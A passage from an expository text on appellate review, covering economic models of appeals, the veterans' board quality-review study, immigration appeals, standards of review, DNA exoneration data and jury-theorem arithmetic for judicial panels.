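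Schwartz also objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only wronged losers appeal, a reviewing judge who understands this can reverse every decision without reading the briefs. But once losers notice that every appeal succeeds, those who deserved to lose will appeal as well. The judge can then learn nothing from the fact that somebody has appealed, and appeals lose the efficiency that came from separating the two groups. Schwartz doubted that the judge and the losers could settle into any stable pattern of behaviour.

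Shavell had seen this problem and proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to infer anything from an appeal. Schwartz answered that a rational judge would have no reason to obey such a rule once he had a case before him. In his *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell took both criticisms to be aimed at his assumption that reviewing judges consider only what happened at trial, and he did not think they were a problem.

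Real courts behave much as Shavell assumed. Suppose the Court of Appeal in the oven case had ignored the presumption in favour of the judgment and reversed because nobody pays for an appeal without good reason. The state supreme court would hardly have let that decision stand. Schwartz's point about who decides to sue is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on how reviewing judges reason. More accurate trials could discourage bad claims even if every reviewing judge kept strictly to the record.

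### How the threat of an appeal affects the first decision

Appeals may also prevent errors. A trial judge who expects the loser to appeal has a reason to get the decision right, or at least to reach one the reviewing court will accept. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, showed that in principle the prospect of appeal can have this effect even if no one appeals.

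Suppose that the correct award in a contract case is $50,000 and that an appeal costs each side $10,000. The trial judge favors the claimant and wants to award $90,000. The defendant will appeal any award above $60,000, because reducing it to $50,000 would save more than the appeal costs. The judge knows this and awards $60,000. Nobody appeals, but the possibility of an appeal has reduced the judge's error from $40,000 to $10,000.

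The cheaper an appeal is, the closer the judge must stay to the correct award. A second level of appeal, also costing $10,000, could let the award differ by up to $20,000 from what the highest court would order, because a loser might have to pay for two appeals to reach that court. The threat of an appeal also works only against decisions that somebody can appeal. In American criminal cases the prosecution ordinarily cannot appeal an acquittal. In disputes over social security benefits the claimant is often the only party, so the threat of an appeal does nothing to stop a judge from being too generous.

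In practice judges cannot predict exactly who will appeal, so appeals do occur and cost money. Shavell shows that the whole system may then cost more than it is worth. The judge's dislike of being reversed also matters here, though it made no difference in the simple case, where the judge always avoided the appeal.

Shavell compares appeals with random monitoring, in which officials check some decisions and punish judges for wrong ones. He describes appeals as "monitoring from below by an informed party" and random checks as monitoring from above by an uninformed one. The threat of an appeal can influence a judge even if nobody appeals, whereas officials have to carry out random checks, which costs money. But under random monitoring, a judge who fears a heavy enough penalty will award exactly $50,000, while the threat of an appeal still leaves $10,000 of error.

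The penalty might have to be very heavy. If officials check one decision in ten, the penalty must be at least nine times as large as the judge's gain from deciding as he likes. Few people would want judges to work under such a threat.

Shavell's simple model assumes that the reviewing court wants the correct decision. He notes that if it wants something else, the trial judge will move towards that instead. If the reviewing judges wrongly believed that the claimant deserved $90,000, the threat of an appeal would make a careful trial judge award at least $80,000. Trial judges' decisions would then look more consistent, and the reviewing court would have little to reverse, but the awards would be less accurate.

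### Judges who relax because someone will check

People can also become careless when they know somebody will check their work. Feess and Sarel compare a trial judge to an office worker who orders burgers for two colleagues by text, on a phone with autocorrect. The phone will fix most typos, so the worker has less need to be careful. But whenever it changes a word, it makes a loud noise that the boss can hear, and it sometimes changes a word that was right.

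In Feess and Sarel's model, a trial judge dislikes hard work, wrong outcomes and the embarrassment of a reversal. When appeals exist, the wish to avoid embarrassment gives the judge a reason to work harder, but concern about outcomes may lead the judge to work less, because the reviewing court will correct many mistakes anyway. Feess and Sarel find that the most important factor is whether the judge's effort also makes the reviewing court more accurate.

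Suppose that losers appeal every decision, and that the reviewing court decides 90 percent of cases correctly whatever the trial judge does. If the judge works harder and raises his own accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, the final decisions are still 90 percent correct. He just gets fewer reversals, 22 instead of 26 in every 100 cases, so a judge who cares only about justice has no reason to work harder. But suppose that harder work at trial also produces a clearer record, and that this raises the reviewing court's accuracy from 90 to 95 percent. The judge's effort now prevents five wrong outcomes in every 100 cases, as many as it would if there were no appeals.

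In Feess and Sarel's general result, appeals make all judges work harder if a judge's effort improves the reviewing court's accuracy at least as much as the judge's own. Otherwise, only judges who worry enough about their reputation work harder. Feess and Sarel suggest that the risk of trial judges relaxing is therefore greater in civil law countries, where appeal courts fully reconsider cases, than in common law countries such as the United States, where appeal courts rely on the facts that the trial court gathered. One earlier model predicted that judges who care about outcomes work less when appeals exist, and another predicted that they work more. According to Feess and Sarel, each prediction depended on a simplifying assumption that the other model did not make.

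This is all theory. Researchers cannot easily test it on real judges because effort is hard to measure and there is no group of similar judges whose decisions nobody can appeal. Feess and Sarel designed a laboratory experiment, but their 2015 draft had no results.

### Random checks of veterans' appeals

Random checks are easier to test because cases are selected by chance. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who were refused disability compensation or other benefits by the Department of Veterans Affairs. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. In 1998 the Board set up a programme to catch legal errors before its decisions went out. Staff attorneys read a random sample of draft decisions and, when they found an error, wrote to the judge recommending a correction.

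In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the programme randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of drafts for review. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been in charge of the programme. If the review removed errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, and the court should have remanded (sent back) fewer of them. The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and they describe their estimates as precise.

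The small sample does not explain this result. Checking 5 percent of decisions could have removed at most about 5 percent of the Board's errors, but the researchers found that even the reviewed decisions were no better than the unreviewed ones. This comparison could, however, miss a benefit that all the judges shared. If they all wrote more carefully because any draft might be picked, as in Shavell's model of monitoring, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved together.

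The researchers think the programme failed because of its design. It was meant both to correct errors and to measure the Board's accuracy, and these purposes conflicted because every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, the Board counted errors extremely deferentially and for over a decade put its accuracy at between 91 and 95 percent. Ames said that some of the Board's most talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

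The Board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, when it decided 62 percent more cases than in 2017. Two of the researchers disputed this figure in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, republished by SIEPR. The Board's attorneys had found inadequate reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions in which the attorneys had found no error, the court reversed or sent back three-quarters of them.

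Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also examined the programme in *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). They found that the attorneys looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and could report one to the judge only if most of them and their chief agreed. The judge could ignore the report, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost some of the data, so the auditors could not verify the rates for two of the four years they examined.

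GAO also found that the court had sent back about 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed, mostly because the Board had not explained them adequately. The Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, defended its record at a November 2023 hearing (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). He said that veterans appealed fewer than 8 percent of the Board's decisions, that most remands were settlements between lawyers that no judge had seen, and that few veterans received more money as a result. When the court's judges ruled on the merits, they affirmed about 500 decisions a year and reversed one or two dozen.

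Arnold had a point about the 80 percent. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, and presumably choose the worst. If they appeal 8 percent of decisions and the court sends back 80 percent of those, it sends back only about 6 percent of everything the Board decides, which is roughly consistent with an accuracy rate of 94 percent.

But the fit is misleading, because a decision that nobody appeals is not necessarily right. Some veterans win and have nothing to appeal, while others give up. Stronger evidence against the Board's figure is how much its attorneys and the court disagreed about the same decisions. They disagreed partly because they defined error differently. The attorneys looked for mistakes beyond dispute, while the court also required adequate reasons, and a badly explained refusal may still be the right answer. Still, the Board set up the programme partly to reduce remands,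 and for that purpose its attorneys were looking for the wrong things.

In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used quality review to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy. They recommend combining management inside such agencies with pressure from courts and from the people affected by the decisions. The Board adopted written procedures in December 2024. A second official now certifies the accuracy figures, and judges now have to state whether they will correct an error. GAO reports that judges have mostly agreed to make corrections. In March 2025 GAO was still waiting for a full plan to study the causes of common errors. The Board rejected GAO's recommendation to examine how consistently its judges decide, saying that judges should be independent.

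The experiment is therefore a poor test of random checking itself. The reviewers worked for the organisation they were grading, recorded only the most obvious errors and could not make a judge change anything. Random selection gave them a fair sample of the Board's decisions, but it could not make them review each decision more thoroughly.

### Immigrants who never appeal

Letting losers choose has a different weakness, because the people a court has wronged most may be the least able to appeal. David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, found evidence of this in American immigration courts, where a judge decides whether to deport somebody and appeals go to the Board of Immigration Appeals. His article "The Failure of Immigration Appeals" (2016) used a government database of more than two million cases, from the early 1990s to 2014, and focused on immigrants the government had not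 detained.

Some immigration judges order deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues. Hausman found that the appeals board was no more likely to reverse the harshest judges than the others, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015). If the judges' caseloads are similar, they cannot all be right, and one would expect the board to reverse the harshest ones more often.

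He attributes this to how much time judges allow. Harsh judges also tend to be impatient, and in some courts their cases end months or even years sooner than other judges' cases. Immigrants need time to raise the thousands of dollars that a lawyer costs, so those whose cases end quickly often never find one, and immigrants without lawyers rarely appeal. The judges most likely to order a deportation are therefore also the most likely to prevent an appeal against it.

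Suppose a patient judge wrongly orders 20 people deported, and 16 of them appeal. If the board reverses 70 percent of the wrong decisions it sees, it will cancel about 11 of the orders and leave about 9 in place. Now suppose an impatient judge wrongly orders 60 people deported, but only 6 of them appeal. The board will cancel about 4 of these orders and leave about 56. Anyone who counted only reversals would think the patient judge was worse.

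In Shavell's terms, these losers may know that the judge was wrong, but they cannot act on what they know. The earlier example of 1,000 decisions also assumes that losers can act on this knowledge. If they had appealed only 20 percent of the wrong decisions, the same share as of the right ones, their appeals would have been no better than a random draw at finding errors. If wronged losers appeal even less often than other losers, a random check finds more errors for the same effort.

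Hausman mainly recommended that the government provide immigrants with lawyers. He also proposed smaller changes, including random review of judges' decisions about continuances, which are postponements of a hearing. Combining appeals with random checks makes sense here, because an immigrant who cannot get a postponement may never find the lawyer who would have appealed. Someone else therefore has to check the judge's refusal. The experience of the veterans' board suggests that the reviewers should not also be responsible for making the immigration courts' statistics look good.

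American policy has since moved the other way. Most immigrants will have 10 days instead of 30 to appeal rulings made on or after 17 December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (2026). EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026) reports that the new rule also requires many appeals to be dismissed without a review of their merits. If Hausman is right about why people fail to appeal, the shorter deadline will mostly exclude people who have not yet found a lawyer, whether or not the judge decided their cases correctly. The number of appeals may well fall, but that would not show that immigration judges were making fewer mistakes.

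## How closely the reviewing court looks, and what it misses

The Court of Appeal in the oven case reviewed the ruling on the emails closely but gave very little scrutiny to the jury's finding about the wider door. Such differences in standards of review can settle an appeal by themselves. Justice Massa of the Indiana Supreme Court began a 2014 opinion on two companion appeals by remarking that "sometimes standards of review decide cases". Suppose two juries hear the same evidence about the phone call, and one believes the owner while the other believes the manager. A reviewing court would uphold both verdicts, although one of them must be wrong.

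### Law, facts and discretion

Reviewing judges decide questions of law afresh (*de novo* review), such as whether the old precedent covers a word like "spring", and give no weight to the trial judge's view. They have more time than the trial judge and usually sit in groups. Their answer will also guide many other trials, so it should not depend on which trial judge heard the case.

The mistakes that remain after fresh review are the reviewing court's own. Oldfather finds fresh review puzzling because appeal judges, whatever their general advantages, are unlikely to have them on every legal question in every case. A trial judge who has spent two weeks listening to bakers and oven builders may understand better than three appeal judges how a contract rule would work in practice.

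Reviewing judges defer much more on facts. When a federal judge has decided the facts without a jury, the appeal judges look for clear error, which means they must be firmly convinced that the trial judge made a mistake. They defer even more to juries, as with the finding about the wider door. They defer because judges and juries at trial are closest to the evidence, according to GMSR's *Appellate Insights*, a guide from a law firm that specialises in appeals. The jurors saw the witnesses and heard how they spoke, while the appeal judges have only a transcript. Deference lets through the mistakes of plausible witnesses. If the manager sincerely misremembered the phone call, his testimony would read the same as if he had remembered it correctly.

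The law also gives trial judges a choice in many decisions. Suppose the bakery's oven expert falls ill and its lawyer asks for a two-week delay. One judge might agree, while another might refuse because the jurors have arranged their time off work. Reviewing courts reverse such decisions only for abuse of discretion. Michigan Courts' *Standard of Review*, a guide for judges, defines this as a decision "outside the range of reasonable and principled outcomes" and explains that there may be no single correct outcome. A judge who gets the law wrong while exercising discretion has automatically abused it.

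Under this standard, a reviewing court will uphold the worse of two reasonable decisions. Two judges in the same courthouse can give opposite answers to the same request and both be upheld. A judge who always chooses the harshest reasonable option may never be reversed.

Lawyers often argue about which standard applies. Whether "spring" is unclear could be a legal question about a document or a factual question about how bakers talk, and the bakery's chances on appeal may depend on which kind of question the court decides it is.

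### Objections that come too late

If the bakery's lawyer had said nothing when the trial judge excluded the emails, the Court of Appeal would probably have refused to consider the point, however wrong the ruling was. Requiring an objection gives the trial judge a chance to correct a mistake on the spot, which is much cheaper than an appeal. It also stops a lawyer from noticing a mistake, keeping quiet, and raising it only if the client loses.

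A party also cannot usually complain of a mistake that it asked for, which lawyers call invited error. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Standards and Scope of Appellate Review* says there is little guidance on how far this doctrine reaches. It also says that an appellant loses any point left out of the brief, even if the trial lawyer objected properly. A lawyer must therefore notice the mistake at trial, and that lawyer or another must notice it on appeal. Courts make exceptions for some obvious and serious errors.

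The rule lets through the mistakes that the trial lawyer missed, so it gives the least protection to people with bad lawyers. In American criminal cases, defendants can argue that the lawyer's failure violated their right to counsel. But they must show that the lawyer's work fell outside a wide range of acceptable performance, and that there is a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result.

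### Errors that courts call harmless

Even if the lawyer objected to a mistake, the reviewing court may find it harmless and not reverse. Long trials nearly always contain some mistake, and a new trial is expensive and relies on older memories. As GMSR puts it, litigants are not entitled to a "perfect trip" through the trial court.

Courts use different tests of harm. In *Indiana's Probable-Impact Test for Reversible Error*, Najam and Warner write that Indiana judges reviewing an ordinary error consider whether they can say with confidence that it more likely than not affected the outcome. When a criminal trial has violated the Constitution, the prosecution must normally prove on appeal, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the error did not contribute to the verdict.

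This question differs from whether the rest of the evidence proves guilt, though the two are easily confused. The U.S. Supreme Court has told judges to consider the verdict the jury actually reached, not one that a jury might have reached without the error. But judges can hardly estimate an error's effect without looking at the other evidence, and that evidence may be false too.

When several pieces of evidence against a defendant are false, each can make the others look harmless to an appeals court. Suppose a witness picks out the wrong man, a laboratory analyst exaggerates how well a hair matches his, and a cellmate invents a confession. On appeal, the man shows that the analyst's testimony was improper. The judges agree but call the error harmless because the witness and the cellmate were convincing. If he had instead exposed the cellmate, they could have pointed to the witness and the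 hair.

### A single question for every appeal

Steinman's *Rethinking Standards of Appellate Review* (2020) proposes replacing the separate standards of review with one. A reviewing court would reverse only if the trial court had made an error of law or if the reviewing court was more likely to reach the correct decision. To compare the two courts, it would consider general advantages, such as the trial judge having seen the witnesses, and the details of the case, including how confident the reviewing judges were and how well the trial judge had reasoned.

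Suppose a judge sitting without a jury believed the manager about the phone call. The reviewing judges might doubt the manager but leave the finding alone because they never saw him testify. But if the trial judge had overlooked a phone bill in the record that showed no call that day, the reviewing judges would have good reason to think their own answer better.

The proposal fits the earlier arithmetic, in which review reduced errors only if the reviewing court was more accurate or intervened only in clear cases. But it requires judges to estimate their own accuracy, and people who disagree with a decision usually think they are right. It also works badly for the request to delay the trial, because there may be no correct decision. The proposal does not answer Oldfather's doubts about fresh review either, because courts would still correct legal errors freely.

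Rewording the standard of review might also change less than it seems to. Dobbins (2016) argues in *Changing Standards of Review* that new wording is unlikely to alter reversal rates unless judges also change their view of what an appeal court is for.

### The first 200 people whom DNA cleared

Usually nobody can tell how many mistakes a reviewing court has let through, but DNA testing made it possible to count them for some American prisoners. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) followed the cases of the first 200 people whom DNA testing exonerated after conviction, from 1989 to April 2007. Nearly all had been in prison for rape, murder or both. They had served 12 years on average, and only nine had pleaded guilty.

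Garrett found written decisions that gave reasons in the cases of 133 of the prisoners later cleared by DNA. He recorded every claim they made, on appeal and in later proceedings such as habeas corpus, and how the courts ruled on it. He counted a reversal only if a court ordered a new trial before DNA cleared the prisoner and no higher court undid the order.

By this measure, 18 of the 133 won a reversal, or 14 percent. Seven of the 18 were among the 12 people sentenced to death, and American courts reverse death penalty cases unusually often. Without those cases, the figure was 11 out of 121, or 9 percent.

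Garrett matched each of these 121 cases with a randomly chosen case that had no DNA test but came from the same state, involved the same type of conviction and had a written decision from the same year. Courts had reversed 12 of the matched cases, or 10 percent. *Innocence Protection in the Appellate Process* (Findley, 2009) gives a rate of 14 percent for both groups, but the matched group had no death penalty cases, so the fair comparison is 9 percent for the 121 DNA cases and 10 percent for the matched ones. People whom DNA later proved innocent had won reversals no more often than similar people who had no DNA test.

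The 18 reversals alone did not free anyone for good. New juries convicted 12 of the defendants again, and DNA cleared the other six before they could be retried.

### What happened to their claims

The table shows how often the exonerees challenged the main types of evidence against them, and how often they won a new trial by doing so. The last three columns cover only people with written decisions.

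| Evidence at trial | Exonerees (of 200) | With written decisions | Challenged it | Won a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness | 158 | 104 | 47 | 4 |
| Forensic | 113 | 77 | 25 | 6 |
| Informant | 35 | 30 | 12 | 1 |
| Confession | 31 | 20 | 13 | 0 |

Many never challenged the evidence. Garrett suggests that some lacked new facts, a capable lawyer, or a legal claim that fit their problem.

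Of those convicted on eyewitness evidence, 29 argued that the police had improperly steered the witness, and all 29 lost. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, a judge may admit an identification that the police influenced if it seems reliable anyway, for instance because the witness is certain. But the police's influence may have caused that certainty. The four who won new trials did so on less direct grounds. One won because the trial judge had not warned the jury that people are worse at recognising faces of another race.

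Ronnie Bullock was among those who lost their appeals. He was sentenced to 60 years for raping a nine-year-old girl in Chicago, after she and a twelve-year-old victim of a similar attack picked him out of lineups. The appeal court rejected his complaint about the identification and called the evidence against him overwhelming. DNA testing cleared him after he had spent eleven and a half years in prison.

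The forensic evidence often fell short of the scientific standards of the time. Garrett checked 61 trial transcripts and found improper expert testimony in 35 of them. In one case, an expert reported a DNA match although nobody had completed the test. A reader who knew the science could have spotted some of the faults from the transcript alone, but few defendants could pay for an expert.

Ten of the people who had given false confessions argued that the police had coerced them or had failed to give the required warnings, but none succeeded. American constitutional law gives a remedy for a coerced confession but not for one that is merely false.

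A court can also be misled about how a confession came about. Earl Washington, a man with an intellectual disability, was on death row in Virginia. A federal appeals court stressed that he had given details of the crime "without prompting". But he was innocent, so he could not have known nonpublic details unless somebody had told him. A jury in a later civil case found that a police investigator had fabricated the confession. The judges' inference was reasonable if the police account was true, and they could see nothing in the record to show that it was false.

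The most direct way to challenge a jury's view of the facts is to claim that the evidence was too weak to convict. Sixty of the 133 made this claim, and one won. Judges must interpret the evidence in the prosecution's favour and uphold the verdict if any rational juror could have convicted. When that means assuming that a mistaken witness was right, they will usually find enough evidence.

### "Overwhelming" evidence against innocent people

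Courts ruled that an error was harmless in 43 of the 133 innocent people's cases, or 32 percent. In about half of these, the court accepted that the error had occurred. In the others, it rejected the claim but added that any error would have been harmless. Courts referred to the prisoner's guilt in half of the 133 cases. They called the evidence "overwhelming" in 13 of the 133, or 10 percent, and in 8 percent of the matched cases, so the word was little help in telling the two groups apart.

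Some courts held to this view even after DNA tests had excluded the defendant. A federal appeals court decided that false testimony about hair had been harmless in Larry Holdren's case, although early DNA tests had excluded him as the source. A California court called the evidence of Leonard McSherry's guilt overwhelming after two rounds of tests had excluded him. The young victim had described details of her attacker's house that matched McSherry's. A test in 2001 excluded him again and identified another man.

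These judges were not necessarily careless. Garrett's 2011 book extended his work to 250 exonerees, and the University of Virginia School of Law's *Book Explores Reasons Behind Wrongful Convictions* reports his finding that many of the prosecutions had looked "uncannily strong" before the DNA tests. Findley adds that appeal judges already know that a jury has convicted, which can make guilt seem more inevitable than it did before the trial.

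Garrett counted 19 dissents from rulings against the exonerees, and in all of them the judges commented on the weakness of the prosecution's case.

### What the comparison cannot show

Most people in the matched group were presumably guilty, but some may have been innocent, and courts may have reversed their convictions for that reason. People whose guilt DNA had confirmed would have been a better comparison group. Garrett found 63 of them, but only 36 had written decisions, and 15 of those 36 were on death row, so he could not use them.

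There were also only 11 reversals in one group and 12 in the other, so a real difference of five percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

A more serious problem is that the sample leaves out innocent people who won an appeal and were then acquitted at a new trial, because they had no need of a DNA test. Suppose juries convict 1,000 innocent people and courts reverse 300 of the convictions. Of those 300 people, 200 go free and 100 are convicted again. That leaves 800 people for DNA to exonerate, 100 of whom have had a reversal. A study of those 800 would report a reversal rate of 12.5 percent, although the courts reversed 30 percent of the wrongful convictions.

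The matched group does not have this problem, because Garrett included reversed cases in it regardless of what happened afterwards. Courts could therefore be more likely to reverse when the defendant is innocent without the comparison showing it. Garrett acknowledges that he was studying known failures.

Findley thinks the effect on the figures is probably small. He points out that the sample includes people who won reversals, and that the matched group, which was not selected in this way, had a similar reversal rate. But the sample includes only those whose reversals did not free them. The matched group's rate measures how often courts reverse serious convictions in general, and it is weak evidence of how often they reverse wrongful ones.

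The exonerees also fought their convictions harder than the matched group did, which makes the courts look worse. Excluding death penalty cases, 31 percent of the exonerees went on to further state proceedings after their appeals, compared with 15 percent of the matched group, and they generally raised more claims. One might expect this to have won them more reversals even if no judge suspected they were innocent.

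The study is therefore weak evidence of how often American courts fail to recognize innocence, but much better evidence that judges' confidence in a prisoner's guilt can be badly misplaced. The latter claim depends only on what judges wrote about people whom DNA later cleared.

### What judges can see in a record

Reviewing courts paid some attention to the facts. Of the 18 reversals, 11 were about unreliable prosecution evidence and four were about evidence that pointed to somebody else. In the matched group, six of the 12 reversals were about unreliable or incomplete evidence.

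In several of these cases, the problem had left evidence that judges could find. Ronald Cotton's lawyer had tried to show the jury that the victim of a similar attack on the same night had identified another man. The trial judge excluded this evidence, much as the judge in the oven case excluded the emails. Because the lawyer had offered it, North Carolina's supreme court could see what the jury had not, and it ordered a new trial. Cotton was convicted again, and DNA later cleared him.

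This suggests only that judges confined to the record can catch procedural errors more easily than false premises in the record itself. A transcript shows whether the trial judge excluded a witness or gave the jury the wrong instructions, but not whether a confident witness identified the wrong person.

The lesson depends more on how review works than on Garrett's success rates, because many purely procedural claims failed too. For example, all 18 exonerees who challenged jury selection lost, and nobody knows how many of them had a sound complaint.

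### Adding facts before the appeal

One remedy is to let new facts into the record before the reviewing court sees it. Findley, who co-directed an organisation in Wisconsin that represents prisoners who claim to be innocent, reanalysed Garrett's data. He found that 25 exonerees had argued in their first appeals that their trial lawyers had failed them. Of these, 22 lost, at least half of them partly because the record lacked the facts they needed. For example, if a lawyer never called an alibi witness, the transcript will not contain what that witness would have said.

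German appeal courts can hear the witnesses again. Wisconsin's arrangement is less drastic. A convicted person gets a new lawyer, who can take new evidence to the trial court before the appeal. If the trial judge rejects it, the appeal court can consider that ruling together with the original conviction.

Findley drew a random sample of 1,000 Wisconsin felony cases from 2005 and 2006. Only 32 defendants challenged their convictions by filing a motion in the trial court or an appeal. Of the 15 who went straight to the appeal court, one won. Of the 14 who first returned to the trial court and had received a ruling, eight eventually won all or part of what they wanted, seven of them without needing the appeal court.

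These numbers are tiny. The defendants also chose their own route, so those with strong new evidence probably chose the trial court, and a win for the defendant doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. But the arrangement clearly helped Anthony Hicks, one of the 200 exonerees. His new lawyer obtained a DNA test that excluded him, and the Wisconsin courts ordered a new trial as part of his first appeal. In most other states he would have had to raise the test results in a later proceeding, with no right to a free lawyer or to money for the test.

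## Panels of judges: votes, independence and divided reasons

New facts help only if the reviewing judges draw the right conclusions from them. Any one judge may fail to do so, which is a reason for several judges to hear an appeal together. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the American law professors Kornhauser and Sager complained that legal theorists wrote about judging as if judges worked alone, and asked why three judges should be better than one at finding a correct answer.

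### The Condorcet jury theorem

The usual answer is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Applied to judges, it rests on five assumptions:

1. The case has two possible outcomes, one of which is correct.
2. All the judges are equally likely to choose the correct one.
3. Each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.
4. The court decides by simple majority.
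5. The judges' votes are independent, so one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If all five conditions hold, adding judges two at a time (to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority on a very large court is almost certain to be right.

Suppose each judge is right 70 percent of the time. The chance that all three judges on a panel are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, which adds 44.1 percent. The majority is therefore right 78.4 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other courts.

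| Judges | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 50% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 50.0% | 26.7% |

The last column shows why the third assumption matters. If a question misleads most judges, a larger court is more likely than a smaller one to get it wrong.

The second assumption matters less. Kornhauser and Sager explain that larger courts still do better if judges differ in ability, as long as they are right more than half the time on average. But a panel can be right less often than its best member. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and two colleagues 60 percent, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time.

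A decision's reliability also depends on how the judges split. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time, a unanimous decision is right 93 percent of the time, but a 2–1 decision is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge. This is also true of a 5–4 decision among nine such judges, because four votes on each side cancel out and leave one.

### When there is no right answer

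All these percentages assume that a vote can be right or wrong, so the theorem applies to judgments but not to preferences, a distinction Kornhauser and Sager draw. Three stewards at a racecourse who vote on whether one jockey cut off another are making judgments about what happened, and some of them may be wrong. When a father lets his three children vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf, they are expressing preferences, and none of them can be mistaken in the ordinary way about what they would like.

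The standard need not be deep. Kornhauser and Sager give the example of the score in a casual basketball game, which is correct only under rules people invented, but a spectator can still get it wrong. They think most theories of law treat judges' votes as judgments. Even a judge who feels free to ignore precedent may be trying to work out what is best for society, not just saying what she would like.

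If Hart is right that the law doesn't settle every case, the judges who split 4–3 over words and intentions in the oven case may have had no correct answer to find. If so, we can't use the theorem to assess their accuracy.

The arithmetic is still useful for estimating how predictable decisions will be. Suppose that 60 percent of the judges in the state favor intentions. A judge chosen at random will decide that way 60 percent of the time, a panel of three 65 percent of the time, and a panel of nine 73 percent of the time. Larger panels make the law more predictable because they follow the prevailing view among judges more closely, even when that view is a prejudice.

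### Nine judges who count as two

The fifth assumption, independence, is the hardest for a court to satisfy. The judges on a panel work from the same record, mostly had a similar education, and discuss the case with each other, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Statisticians measure how far the judges' errors coincide by a correlation, φ. It is 0 if one judge's error says nothing about whether another is wrong, and 1 if they are always wrong in the same cases. If k judges have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

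k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from setting the variances of two averages equal and solving for n. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The average of k correlated votes has the larger variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ), because their errors cancel out less.

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent votes. Three judges with the same correlation count as about 1.7, and adding more judges at that correlation can never raise the count above 2.5.

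The effective number of votes alone does not determine how often the majority is right. Suppose 75 cases in 100 are ordinary, and each judge gets 87 percent of them right. In the other 25, something misleads every judge, such as a letter missing from the record, and each is right only 20 percent of the time. Each judge is then right about 70 percent of the time overall, and the correlation is about 0.4. A panel of three gets about 74 cases right and a panel of nine about 75, so adding six judges yields only about one more correct decision in 100. If the judges instead all voted together in 40 percent of cases and independently in the rest, the correlation would again be 0.4, but a panel of nine would get about 82 right.

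Nobody knows how correlated real judges' errors are, because measuring this requires knowing which votes were wrong. Agreement isn't enough to go on, since judges who always agree may all be right. Researchers can measure the correlation where there is an answer key. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this for nine language models and found a correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

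### How judges' votes depend on their colleagues

Researchers can, however, study whether real judges influence each other. Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined 4,958 published decisions by three-judge panels on controversial subjects, such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental rules. They classified each vote as liberal or conservative, and used the party of the appointing president as a rough measure of each judge's politics.

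The table shows how often judges voted for the liberal side, leaving out the subjects in which party made little or no difference.

| | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic appointee | 45% | 51% | 63% |
| Republican appointee | 30% | 35% | 44% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. Because the courts assign judges to panels at random, the panels should have received similar cases, so the judges' colleagues probably influenced their votes.

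Across all the subjects, panels of three Republican appointees decided for the liberal side 34 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for panels with one Democratic appointee, 50 percent with two and 61 percent with three. At least 27 in every 100 comparable cases would therefore have come out differently before three Democratic appointees than before three Republican appointees. If those cases had right answers, one of the two panels would have been wrong in each.

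Some of this difference would arise even if judges ignored each other, because a panel of three judges with the same leaning has no member with the opposite leaning. Sunstein and colleagues calculated that independent voting would have produced a gap of 23 percentage points in the subjects where the panel's make-up mattered, compared with the actual gap of 35 points.

The pattern had exceptions. In criminal appeals and in disputes over government takings of property, neither a judge's own party nor the colleagues' parties made much difference. In abortion and death penalty cases, the judge's own party mattered a great deal, but the colleagues' parties hardly mattered. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges' convictions on these two subjects are too strong for the other judges on the panel to sway them.

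A colleague's sex or race can matter as well as party. Hu found in *Broadening Diversity on the Bench* that having at least one female or black judge on a panel made a liberal decision more likely, although a judge's sex or race had no significant effect on that judge's own vote.

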